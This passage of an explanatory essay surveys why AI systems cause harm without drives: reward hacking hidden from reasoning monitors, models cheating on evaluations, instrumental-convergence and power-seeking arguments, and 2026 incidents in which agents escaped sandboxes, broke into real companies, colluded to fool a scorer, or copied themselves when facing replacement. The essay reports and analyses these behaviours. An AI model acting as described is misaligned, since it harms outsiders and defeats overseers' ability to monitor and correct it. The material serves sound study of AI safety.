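Selection can spread such a habit quickly, even if the model never prefers shortcuts. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at a hard problem, 10 of them with a shortcut. Shortcuts pass the tests 90% of the time and honest attempts pass 40% of the time, so 9 shortcuts and 36 honest attempts succeed. If each new batch resembles the successes from the one before, shortcuts will make up 20% of the second batch, 36% of the third and 56% of the fourth. Real training adjusts weights gradually and does not copy whole attempts, but it also shifts the model towards shortcuts.

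Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Suppose the developer penalises shortcuts but can recognise them only when they appear in that reasoning. An attempt that takes a shortcut keeps its points if the shortcut doesn't appear there, so training favours unmentioned shortcuts, which look to an observer like concealment.

Google found evidence of this while developing Gemini 4 Argon, which *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) introduced in October. A penalty on shortcuts had accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. To estimate the effect, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analysed a small training run that was not part of any released model. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results. During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning,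 while features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that went unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If those features are a fair guide to the number of hacks, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned hacks would have risen from about 11 to about 46, and openly mentioned ones would have fallen from about 89 to 80. A developer who judged the model by its reasoning would have thought it was improving.

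In a comparable run without the penalty on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty is the most likely cause of the drop. But this was one small run, and other models might respond differently. The results also don't establish whether the model was in any sense trying to hide something. Selection explains them without that assumption, but it would also favour a model that had learned to deceive, if deception scored well. Researchers have mostly argued about such pressures qualitatively. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), published in December, offers a way to measure which parts of training make a given trait more common.

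### Cheating that nobody asked for

Finished models cheat too, though how often is hard to count. The UK's AI Security Institute counts a model as cheating when it goes outside the permitted scope of a test or does something the rules explicitly forbid. The institute used another language model to read the records, and treats its counts as lower bounds because that model can miss cases. The American standards agency NIST had people check every case of successful cheating it reported, but also warns that its search may have missed some. One kind of cheating NIST describes is finding information that would not exist in the real situation the test imitates, as when a student comes across the answer sheet.

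AISI didn't instruct any model to cheat in its tests, and some models broke rules they had correctly identified. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about forbidden actions in a hacking exercise and then carried them out, while Claude Mythos Preview recognised the rules but treated its own case as an exception. Ignorance of what people wanted can't explain these cases. A model can state a rule accurately and still break it if its training rewarded finishing the task more than staying within the rules.

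AISI also warns that cheating could do more harm as models become more capable, even if its rate stays constant, because they could find methods that are harder to detect and more damaging if they work. In several tests during 2026, agents broke into real companies' systems.

### Causing a harm and directing it

Those who think AI does only what people direct it to do can respond that every case began with a human mistake. The makers of the health-care program chose cost as their measure when they should have chosen illness, and Google's engineers let a penalty apply where it shouldn't have. On this view, the software did what people had set it up to do, and the remedy is to choose better measures.

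The health-care case supports much of that response, because a better measure was available and it removed most of the bias. People also caused every one of these harms. But if a result was a mistake, nobody intended it, which counts against the claim that people directed it.

Even a careful designer probably could not avoid every bad measure. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares AI designers with people who write contracts. Even competent lawyers can't write a contract that covers every situation, and designers can't write a reward that includes everything that matters to the people it affects. Designers can still look for the consequences of what they left out and revise the measure, and they may be careless about this even when their original choice was reasonable.

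A pricing agent can do harm even when its objective matches what the company wants. When a company that wants profit tells an agent to maximise long-run profit, customers lose if the agent charges high prices. The objective never included their interests, so correcting errors in how the company expressed its aims would leave the high prices in place.

If directing a harm means asking for it or knowingly accepting it, the cases come out differently.

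| Case | What people asked for | What happened | Did anyone direct it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-care program | Predictions of cost | Sicker Black patients missed out on extra care | Nothing suggests it before the bias came to light |
| Pricing agents | Long-run profit | Prices above the competitive level | Not at first; a company that notices and carries on accepts it |
| Google's training run | Fewer shortcuts | More shortcuts that the model did not mention | No, the penalty had the opposite aim |
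| Cheating on tests | A finished task within the rules | Forbidden actions | No, the rules prohibited them |
| Poster sellers' software | Prices fixed by agreement | Customers paid the fixed prices | Yes |

In a real case of harm by direction, the US Justice Department in 2015 charged David Topkins, who had agreed with competitors to fix the prices of posters on Amazon's marketplace and had written software to carry out the agreement. A pair of Q-learning programs could produce similar prices to his. The two cases differ in what people knew and intended, which studying the software's output would not reveal.

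People's knowledge also changes over time. The hospital that used the cost-based program before 2019 could truthfully say that it did not know about the bias, but a hospital that read the study and kept the same measure would be accepting the result, even though the software and the harm were the same as before. The same applies to pricing, now that researchers have published the experiments. Daniel Glad, a US Justice Department official whom Fish and colleagues quote, told a conference in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance", and that a company has to understand how its pricing technology works.

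The idea of direction is harder to apply to the models that cheated. The testers had written down what was forbidden, and in some cases the model had restated it. Even if training made the rule-breaking likely, an expressly forbidden outcome is about as far from a directed one as a human-made system can produce.

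## Does having a goal create something like a survival drive?

People can correct a bad measure only if the system doesn't get in their way. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Steve Omohundro argued that a system with a goal would often have a reason to get in the way, even if nobody had given it a survival instinct. The core of the argument is this:

1. A system chooses its actions by how well they serve some goal.
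2. Whatever the goal is, the system will usually be more likely to reach it if it keeps running.
3. The system will therefore tend to choose actions that keep it running, unless something else outweighs them.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its best-known form in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He argued that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. Many of those goals would still require the same means, such as staying in existence, keeping one's goals unchanged and acquiring resources. These are instrumental goals, which a system pursues only because they help it reach another goal. The claim that very different final goals lead to the same instrumental goals is called instrumental convergence.

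The argument needs only an outcome that the system steers toward, so despite Boden's complaint, it does not assume that machines can care. The resulting reason to survive resembles a drive in that nobody has to assign it, but unlike hunger or fear, it comes from the task and disappears when the task is over.

### The coffee robot

Stuart Russell's example is a robot sent to fetch coffee, which "can't fetch the coffee if it's dead". In 2019 LeCun shared on Facebook the article he had written with Zador. Russell, Zador and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Francesca Rossi joined the argument in the comments, which *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces.

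Russell described a simple mathematical model in which a robot's only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person might switch the robot off on the way, and the robot can press a button that switches the person off. However small the chance of an interruption, the robot's best strategy includes pressing the button.

Suppose fetching the coffee earns 1 point and the person would interrupt 1% of the time. The other rows of the table change the model in ways that Zador and LeCun had in mind.

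| Model | Average score with the button | Average score without it | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the coffee counts | 1 | 0.99 | Press |
| Pressing leads other people to stop the robot 5% of the time | 0.95 | 0.99 | Don't press |
| Disabling a person costs 10 points | −9 | 0.99 | Don't press |
| The coffee has already arrived | Nothing more to gain | Nothing more to gain | No difference |

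Zador objected that attacking people is risky because they may retaliate. He added that a robot too powerful for retaliation to matter could put a force field around its off switch and leave everyone alive. Russell replied that researchers also want to avoid a robot nobody can switch off. LeCun pointed out that the robot's reason to protect itself ends once it has brought the coffee, and that only a very foolish designer would leave out a term to protect people.

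The top row of the table is enough to answer the claim that a machine needs an instinct for dominance before it becomes dangerous. Russell compared the objections to denying that 2+2=4 because one of the twos might have been a three. But the calculation doesn't show that anyone will build the robot in that row, and the rest of the exchange was about whether anyone would. LeCun compared the worry to a fear of cars without brakes and asked, "why would we be so stupid as to not include brakes?" Russell answered that companies make this kind of mistake all the time, for instance when they choose what people see on social media by maximising clicks. LeCun said that Facebook had stopped doing that several years earlier. Russell took this as proof of his point, because a platform with billions of users had been running on the wrong objective.

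Facebook's history supports both of them, since the company chose a bad objective and later replaced it. But the recommendation software had no means of obstructing the engineers. A capable planner might, and it would have a reason to, because the calculation gives the same result if the person in the top row wants to send the robot on a different errand instead of switching it off. LeCun's plan to update objectives whenever problems appear therefore depends on a safeguard that works before the first update. He thought this was manageable because engineers can alter a machine's objective directly, which they can't do with people, and because specialised machines could police any that misbehaved. Bengio suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of getting the values right, while Russell was not willing to take even that risk.

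LeCun also remarked that essentially no AI system was autonomous, since developers trained systems in advance and the systems then carried out their tasks without regard to the objective. That was a fair description in 2019, but it is a weaker reply now that agents make and revise plans for whatever task a user gives them.

### Counting goals

The coffee robot example involves one machine with one goal. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) asked what is true for most goals. They considered both people who expect machines to seek power and people who think this fear comes from treating machines like humans.

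Suppose an agent can either shut down permanently or keep running and choose one of three outcomes, A, B or C. Nobody knows what the agent values, so let the values of the four possible endings (shutdown, A, B and C) be independent draws from one continuous distribution. Ties then have probability zero, and each ending is equally likely to have the highest value. Shutdown is best with probability 1/4, so staying on is best with probability 3/4. With n outcomes to choose from, the probability that staying on is best is n/(n+1), which is 90% for nine outcomes and 99.9% for 999.

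Turner and colleagues prove a more general result that doesn't depend on how the values are drawn. Any four different numbers, such as 10, 6, 3 and 1, can be assigned to the four endings in 24 ways. Shutdown gets the highest number in six of these, and in the other 18 the agent does better by staying on. When Turner and colleagues write that "most" reward functions favour avoiding shutdown, they mean most of these rearrangements, whatever the starting numbers. Their example is the video game Pac-Man, in which a player who dies is stuck on one final screen, while a player who stays alive can reach thousands of other situations. If the rules stay the same and only the scoring changes, the best long-run strategy under most scoring systems does not involve dying immediately.

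They define power similarly, as the average, over many possible goals, of the best result an agent can get from its current state. If each outcome's value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, an agent with only one available outcome can expect 1/2, and an agent that can choose the better of two can expect 2/3. Power in this sense means having useful options, and it doesn't have to involve power over anyone.

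The result assumes that the agent always finds the best strategy, can see everything relevant about its situation, and faces a finite number of possible situations. It also treats shutdown as a single ending and counts every rearrangement of the values equally, although designers try to choose good rewards rather than assigning them at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this, but suspect that it may be hard to find rewards that give no incentive for harmful power-seeking.

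Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, dropped the requirement that the agent be perfect. They found that a decision procedure tends to seek power if it is retargetable, meaning that changing a setting, such as the reward function, can redirect it to different outcomes. Some crude procedures qualify, such as picking the best of a few randomly sampled plans. However, Turner has come to think that optimal behaviour is a misleading guide to trained systems, which need not aim at the reward used to train them.

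### Dreamland

The philosopher David Thorstad objects mainly to the counting. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that an agent can move around in but never leave. The only activity there is internal and harmless, such as counting sheep.

In the small case above, suppose that Dreamland has nine states and the agent can settle in any of them. Nine of the twelve possible endings are now in Dreamland, so an agent with randomly drawn values prefers Dreamland with probability 3/4. The same reasoning that implied most agents would avoid shutdown now implies that most would choose to stay in Dreamland forever, and that developers could make AI safe by adding enough states to Dreamland.

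Thorstad sympathises with the reply that a sensible agent would see that the nine states are practically the same and value them about equally, but thinks this reply gives up the counting argument. If the agent treats the nine dream states as one outcome, like shutdown, we can predict little about what it will do from the number of states in a model. The probability of 3/4, for example, depended on treating A, B and C as three separate outcomes.

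Thorstad also doubts that we can learn about real agents by rearranging their values. A person might value helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers produces a robber. Adding blackmail and murder to the list creates many more rearrangements that favour crime, but it doesn't make the person any more likely to have become a criminal, because upbringing, like AI training, doesn't assign values at random.

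This is a strong objection to reading the theorem as a forecast. It is much weaker against Russell's coffee robot argument, because that argument starts from a known goal and doesn't rely on counting. Dreamland contains no coffee, so a robot that earns points only for coffee would have no reason to go there. An argument about a particular system therefore has to start from what that system steers toward, which the theorem does not specify.

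### Useful, pursued, and pursued to catastrophe

Thorstad separates three claims that discussions of instrumental convergence often run together:

- Power would help an agent to reach a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue power.
- They would pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Most people want some money, but few would rob a bank for it, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. Melanie Mitchell similarly remarks that people sent to fetch a coffee don't gather power on the way. They have many other concerns, and the errand is a small one.

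Mitchell's comparison shows that having a goal is not enough to produce ruthless behaviour. It is reassuring about machines only to the extent that something restrains them as those other concerns restrain a person. In the table, the person fetching coffee belongs in the row with a penalty for disabling people. An agent in the top row has no such penalty. If Bostrom is right that intelligence can be combined with almost any goal, intelligence alone would not give the agent one.

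Thorstad thinks language models probably have something like human moral judgment, because they learn from an enormous amount of human writing. In an example of Russell's, a superintelligent system gives everyone tumours because this is the fastest way to test cancer treatments. Thorstad told GPT-4o to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, and asked if it would give people tumours. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. He grants that simpler systems have learned the wrong goal, such as a program trained to open chests with keys that collected the keys and ignored the chests. But he expects such errors to decrease as training covers more situations.

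GPT-4o's answer is evidence that the model can recognise the harm, but it is weak evidence about what a model would do in the middle of a long task, since some models in the British tests restated a rule correctly and then broke it. Breaking the rules of a hacking exercise is also very far from causing a catastrophe, so the tests support the claim that some agents pursue forbidden means but do not prove Thorstad's last claim.

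### Biases and guarantees

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that a superintelligent agent, Sia, has desires picked at random. Sia chooses whatever has the highest expected value by those desires. In a one-off choice between two acts, she is equally likely to prefer either one, even if one of them is shutting herself down.

The probability in the small case was 3/4 because the agent could stay on and then choose the best of A, B and C. If chance picked one of the three instead, staying on would have no advantage, and under Gallow's assumptions the probability would fall to 1/2.

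Gallow finds three biases:

- Sia is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance.
- In many situations she is more likely than not to keep her present desires.
- She is more likely to choose acts that allow for more choices later.

Suppose Sia can either keep her desires and then choose between two prizes, or adopt new desires that will make her take the first prize. Keeping her desires gives her the better of two possible endings by her present standards, while changing them gives her only one. If the values of the three endings are independent draws from one continuous distribution, each is equally likely to be the best, so she keeps her desires with probability 2/3. This is the bias that matters most for LeCun's proposal to update objectives, and Gallow accepts that it might make Sia less willing to let people shut her down in order to change her.

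In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), Southan, Ward and Semler argue that an agent can give up a goal without being instrumentally irrational, because once it has given up the goal, it cannot be failing to take the means to it. Even if they are right about rationality, a planner that ranks actions by their effect on its present goal would still give a low rank to actions that would make it lose that goal.

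A bias toward more choices is also different from a bias toward survival. Gallow imagines that Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game with her alive, or play Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of death. If she survives a round, she gets the same choice again. Assuming again that her desires are random, she is much more likely to play, because more possible plans begin with playing. A bias may also be small. If someone asks you for a number between one and a billion, you are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but you probably won't say either.

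Even when resources would be useful to an agent, pursuing them may not be worth the time or the risk of failure. Gallow would find a billion dollars useful but is not going to try to become a billionaire, because of the time it would take and the likelihood of failure. Similarly, if Sia's only goal were to bring somebody a quart of milk as soon as possible, any effort to build up resources would delay the delivery.

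Gallow concludes that these biases do not make catastrophe the default outcome, and that we need empirical work on what such systems will desire to find out how dangerous they are. Both conclusions follow from what he shows. But Tarsney (2025) points out in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that a modest probability can still matter when the stakes are high. A 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power "would be more than enough to worry about".

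### When one could predict power-seeking

Tarsney asks when someone who doesn't know an agent's goals could predict that it will seek power. He treats power as the range of results, with their probabilities, that an agent can bring about. If one option lets an agent do everything another would, and more, an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose it. If the option widens the agent's range in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it. Survival roughly fits this pattern, because an agent that stays on can usually get the same results as if it were off by doing nothing.

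Real choices mostly involve giving something up, and then the prediction can fail. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of situations by power could tell us which way an agent with unknown goals will probably go. The proof compares two kinds of control. With four possible outcomes, suppose that an agent can either

(a) rule out one outcome, which leaves a 1/3 chance of each of the others, or

(b) raise one outcome to a 1/2 chance, which leaves 1/6 for each of the others.

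An agent that is happy with any outcome except one disaster will choose (a), which rules out the disaster, over (b), which leaves a 1/6 chance of it. An agent that cares about only one prize will choose (b), which gives it a 1/2 chance of the prize instead of 1/3. Neither option offers more power in a sense that would predict both choices, so predicting them requires knowing something about the agent's goals.

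The prediction that an agent will seek power is much more reliable when the agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Such power would help with almost any goal, so most agents would be inclined to seek it unless they had to risk or give up a lot, or their prospects were already good. In a world with many strong rivals, where seeking power is dangerous and means giving up other opportunities, the usefulness of power may be a very poor guide to whether an agent will seek it.

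One agent can have near-absolute power without taking anything from anyone else. Tarsney imagines friends who all want the same pizza but would each give way if another asked for different toppings, so each can get any pizza they like. Agents compete for power when they want different things and won't defer. Whether the coffee robot is dangerous likewise depends on what else its goals include and how easily it could win such a contest. Designers have some control over the goals. How easily the robot could win depends on permissions, security and the abilities of everyone else, and may change as systems improve.

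### Would it help to remove the goals as well?

Gallow asks why an intelligent machine has to have desires, given that most technology works without them. If having a goal gives a system a reason to avoid being switched off, one solution is to build systems that have no goals in the world.

Bengio and colleagues (2025) have since taken up this idea in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, which proposes a system called Scientist AI that would explain and predict the world but not act in it. One part would generate theories to explain the data. Another would use those theories to estimate how probable each answer to a question is, and its estimates would reflect the uncertainty when several theories fit. People could use Scientist AI for research or as a guard on other systems. Before an agent sent an email or deleted a file, for example, Scientist AI would estimate the probability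 that the action would cause harm, and a separate program would block the action if the estimate was too high. In June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit, to develop the design.

A system that only estimates probabilities has no goal to protect, so Russell's argument does not apply to it directly. But predictions can change what they predict, and this could give the system something like a goal. Suppose a bank has a 10% chance of failing if the published forecast is 10%, and a 99% chance if the forecast is 99%, because people would then all withdraw their money. Either forecast would be accurate, but the 99% forecast would score better on squared error, a common measure of forecasts. Its average error would be about 0.01, compared with 0.09 for the 10% forecast. If developers kept training the system on how its published forecasts turned out, they would be rewarding it for starting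 bank runs. Like the programs that raised prices, the system could do this without any desire for the result.

Developers can avoid this by not scoring a forecast on events that it may have influenced. The researcher Stuart Armstrong has proposed scoring such a system only on randomly chosen occasions when nobody reads its answer, so that influencing people can't raise its score. The system would then learn to forecast what happens if nobody reads the forecast. This is what a bank regulator needs when deciding whether to step in, but it is less useful to a customer who wants to know what will happen now that newspapers have published the warning.

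It's also easy to turn a predictor into an agent. A program could repeatedly ask Scientist AI which action would most probably raise a company's profits and then take that action, much as existing agents do with a language model. Companies have strong commercial reasons to build one. The design's safety therefore depends partly on who has access to it and what they connect it to.

A predictor can do harm without being made into an agent if it predicts the wrong thing. The hospital software that ranked patients by expected cost made no plans and had no reason to resist correction, yet sicker patients still missed out on care. Removing goals would address the danger that Omohundro and Russell describe, but not the danger of using a bad measure.

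### Giving machines needs

In *Homeostasis and Soft Robotics in the Design of Feeling Machines* (2019), the neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio, by contrast, proposed building robots that can be harmed and have to look after themselves. Homeostasis is the process by which a living body keeps conditions such as temperature within the range it needs to survive. A robot made of soft materials full of sensors could monitor its own condition in a similar way, and they suggested that these signals might become something like feelings. Events would then be good or bad for the robot itself, much as they would be for Di Paolo's imagined robot. They hoped that this would make machines more adaptable, and that a robot that also felt something of what others feel would behave well toward them.

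Man, Damasio and Hartmut Neven tested the claim about adaptability in *Need is All You Need* (2022). They trained neural networks to recognise handwritten digits or pictures of clothing, and made each network's learning rate, the size of the adjustments it makes to its weights, depend on what it recognised. A network that misclassified an image could therefore damage its own ability to learn. When the researchers kept changing which label went with which picture, these networks adapted better than ordinary ones, and their advantage was greatest when the labels changed fastest. The result concerns learning in small networks and has no bearing on whether a machine with needs would be kind.

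Naoto Yoshida and Man studied kindness more directly in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024). They simulated pairs of agents that each had to maintain their own condition. In one version, an agent could observe its partner's condition. In another, the partner's distress also worsened the agent's own condition. Agents learned to help only in the second version. Having needs and knowing about a partner's needs did not make the agents helpful until the researchers linked the partner's condition to their own.

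The environments were very simple, but the result should worry anyone who hopes that needs alone will make machines care about people. Suppose the coffee robot needs to stay charged, which is worth 5 points to it, and the coffee has already arrived. A robot without this need has nothing left to gain by avoiding the off switch, but this one still has 5 points to lose, on this errand and every later one. If it also shares the distress of anyone it disables, its designers would have to make sure that this distress takes away more points than the robot expects to save by disabling the person. Otherwise, it won't leave the person alone.

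## What do recent tests and incidents show about harm without drives?

The coffee robot is a thought experiment, but in 2026 AI agents broke into real organisations' computers while trying to pass tests that people had set them. The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and published an assessment of four such incidents in September.

### What the models were told and what was true

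All four incidents happened during "capture the flag" exercises, which companies use to measure a model's hacking skills before release. The model reads a fictional scenario and must break into a target machine to find a hidden piece of text, the flag. Anthropic had switched off the filters that normally block hacking, as is standard in these exercises. The prompts stated that the model had no internet access but did not specify which systems it was allowed to attack. But a mistake in the set-up, which an outside firm had built, gave the models internet access without either company knowing.

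| Model | What went wrong in the exercise | What the model did to outsiders | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Its plan for finding the flag led onto the real internet | Published a malicious package in PyPI, a public library of Python software, and got into a security company's database | The session timed out while the model was preparing another package |
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | The fictional company had nearly the same name as a real one | Downloaded the real company's user data and, in at least one run, deleted a user's account | The company's system stopped responding |
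| An internal research model | Its target shut down after 24 hours | Broke into an unrelated organisation's system | The model recognised a real company and stopped |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | The model accidentally cut off its own target | Broke into an outsider's machine and read one person's private information | The model used up its budget |

Mythos 5 needed an email address to publish its package. It looked for a phone number to register one, then for money to pay for the number, before finding a free email service. At one point it wrote that publishing to the real library would be an attack and not okay, but then decided that it was probably in a simulation. When 15 outside systems installed the package, the model assumed they were scripted actors in the exercise. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security companies, which install new packages to inspect them,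 and the library removed this one within an hour. The damage was limited by these circumstances, not by anything the model did.

### Changing the evidence

Anthropic's researchers read what the models wrote while they worked and ran experiments that would be impossible with a person. They returned a model to an earlier point in its task, changed something in the text it was working from, and let it continue, repeating this many times. If a model attacked only because it believed everything was simulated, evidence against that belief should have made it attack less.

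The researchers also checked whether Mythos 5 could recognise the real internet. When they showed fresh copies of the model the results of its actions one at a time, the copies judged 79% of them to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly concluded this about only 1%. The table shows what happened when they changed the evidence or the instructions.

| Model | What the researchers added | Result |
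|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Signs that the internet was real | The model wrote that the target might be real in 88% of runs, up from about 11%, but went out of bounds about as often as before (roughly 45%) |
| Mythos 5 | A flat statement that the system was live on the public internet | It never published the package by the original route, though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do so |
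| Mythos 5 | A reminder to touch only the systems named in the task | It stopped in 90% of runs if the reminder had just arrived, and in 40% if it had arrived three turns earlier |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the target was a long-established business | It accessed the target in 67% of runs, compared with 69% without the record |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the target that access was not permitted | 23% of runs, nearly all of them only reading |
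| Opus 4.7 | An explicit note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

Signs that the internet was real changed what Mythos 5 wrote much more than what it did. Anthropic calls this recklessness, meaning a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task. Mythos 5 carried on until the evidence was unambiguous, whereas a person who thinks a gun might be loaded points it away from people without waiting for proof. In follow-up questioning, it sometimes wrote that there was some chance of real harm. When the researchers then asked why it was continuing, it retracted this in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled back in only 7%.

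Anthropic also found biased reasoning, a tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way allows the task to continue. This reasoning also misled a second AI program that Anthropic uses to look for dangerous behaviour. The program flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning and about 50% when it could not. It is less clear whether Mythos 5 itself believed this reasoning. It admitted possible harm 27% of the time when the researchers described its answer as a private note, compared with 13% when they did not. Tools that translate a network's internal activity into words gave some hints of unspoken doubt, but these tools can make things up, and Anthropic treats their results as weak evidence.

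Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. When the researchers asked whether the company was real, it usually said yes, but it also usually said it had permission to be there, because it could reach the company from the exercise and the names matched. It had hardly ever asked itself who had given that permission, and when the researchers asked, it conceded every time that its actions weren't allowed.

The internal model's decision to stop may have been luck rather than good judgment. When the researchers replayed that moment, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of runs. If every further ten actions brought the same independent chance of stopping, the model would have stopped within 400 actions about 90% of the time. But if it kept repeating the same reasoning, it might never have stopped, and Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

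To compare models from a fresh start, Anthropic built a simulated version of the exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted systems. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as breaking into an outsider's system or deceiving someone, in 82% of runs. Two newer models did so less often, Opus 5 in 31% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in 33%.

These figures are a better guide to the differences between models than to how often such harm would happen in ordinary use, because another AI program ran the simulation and was trying to provoke bad behaviour. In every run with a severely harmful action, the model had also written, correctly in this case, that its surroundings or the people in them were fake.

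Anthropic thinks the same behaviour is unlikely when nobody has asked a model to hack. But it found related behaviour in simulated programming and data tasks that a model could complete only by crossing a boundary. Mythos 5 tried to cross it in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none.

### Why the diagnosis changed

Anthropic first described three of the incidents in July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It judged them closer to "a harness and operational failure" than an alignment failure, meaning that the problem lay mainly in the equipment around the models and not in what the models were disposed to do. The models had been wrongly told that they had no internet access, so it was arguably reasonable for them to take what they found as simulated. The newest of the three models stopped by itself, which the company saw as a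 hopeful sign.

By the end of August, in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company blamed both the set-up and the models. The September assessment went further and called the models' behaviour misaligned. Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said it believed. Three results in particular undermined the July account:

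- Mythos 5 could recognise most of the evidence as real when it saw each piece separately.
- Making the evidence stronger changed its words but not its actions, until nothing was left to interpret.
- The newest model rarely stopped when the researchers replayed the moment at which it had stopped.

The two diagnoses explain different parts of the incidents. The open connection let the models reach real companies, and the incidents would not have happened without it. But it does not explain why the models carried on after signs appeared that the companies were real. Anthropic needed the experiments to find out why, because the original records contained the models' own explanations and little evidence to check them against.

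In both July and September, Anthropic found no sign that any model was pursuing a goal beyond the exercise. In September it also found that none had tried to hide what it was doing. The models did serious damage to targets that nobody had chosen while pursuing a goal that people had given them.

Anthropic found no single cause in training, but it did find a decision that probably made things worse. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5. One practised on tasks that a legitimate obstacle made impossible, where it could earn a reward only by accepting failure. The other skipped this practice, and its training also penalised unnecessary questions. This second version gave up less often and asked fewer questions. It did slightly worse on the company's safety tests, but employees found it much more usable, so Anthropic chose it. The company now calls leaving out the practice tasks a mistake.

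### The Hugging Face incident

Anthropic began its search after OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, disclosed a larger incident. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the break-in as a warning that AI agents can now take "dangerous actions that no human directed".

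The agents were working on a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and many of the exercises were probably impossible. The agents were supposed to work alone and without the internet, but they found ways around both restrictions and began leaving one another messages. Of the tasks they discussed, 93% came from those 198.

Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying the records. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 of them joined the attack.

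Many agents had already found the right answer by cheating. They kept going because they had read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how they got the answer. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. But OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how they got the answer, so they could have earned full marks by submitting the one they had.

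Agents in the incident collected passwords and access that might help with many different tasks, much as Bostrom predicted in arguing that a goal makes power and survival useful. Their behaviour fits a survival drive less well. Some agreed to experiments that would end their own runs or ruin their chance of passing, because the results would help the other agents. One had a large budget left but reasoned that the sacrifice was rational because its own attempt was already nearly worthless. Another wanted to delay, and seems to have gone ahead after a fellow agent pressed it to keep its promise. These agents seem to have valued continuing to run roughly to the extent that it helped beat the scorer.

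Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined because they expected the group's research to be useful and tended to help their peers. One agent paused to consider whether the attack was permitted, then continued when another agent posted a go-ahead that no human had approved. A few refused to take part. OpenAI attributes the attack to four habits: cheating for reward, persisting with tasks that seem impossible, communicating without permission, and adopting goals from other agents.

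The investigators had to rely heavily on one of OpenAI's own models to read the records, and they warn that it made mistakes and may have described the agents too charitably. They did not study how training had produced the behaviour. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent researchers to investigate the "motives" behind the most serious incidents at AI companies, and how training and deployment produced them. METR has also agreed to examine the Claude incidents.

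### Two stories in which people supplied the goal or the plan

Some well-known stories about AI motives are much weaker evidence. Quanta Magazine reviewed the records of two tests that public figures had cited as signs of manipulation and a will to survive.

The historian Yuval Noah Harari has often told how GPT-4, when it could not solve a visual puzzle that websites use to keep out bots, hired a human through TaskRabbit and lied about having poor eyesight. According to one magazine, researchers at the Alignment Research Center had told the model to hire a person and given it a TaskRabbit account, a false name and a credit card. They also communicated with the worker on its behalf and reminded the model of the plan when it lost track. The model didn't devise the scheme, but it did make up the excuse about its eyesight, which is an example of a model deceiving someone to complete a task.

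The other story comes from Geoffrey Hinton, who told an audience in 2025 that a chatbot had copied itself to another server after learning it would be replaced. Hinton took this to mean that it did not want to be shut down. The magazine found a test by Apollo Research in which people had told the chatbot to promote renewable energy at all costs. They then let it find an email saying that the company no longer wanted to promote renewable energy and was therefore replacing the chatbot. The email also made clear how the chatbot could copy itself. Hinton told the magazine that he had relied on a paragraph in a report by Anthropic, so he may have had a different test in mind.

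The Apollo test is poor evidence of a survival instinct, because people gave the model a reason to survive and a way to do it. It is also a weak illustration of the coffee robot argument, because the researchers told the model that nothing else mattered, which most users don't do. Researchers have tested in other ways whether models resist being switched off, but they disagree about whether resistance would show a goal of surviving. Hinton thinks it would, while Melanie Mitchell argues that people are tempted to see such a goal because models use fluent language.

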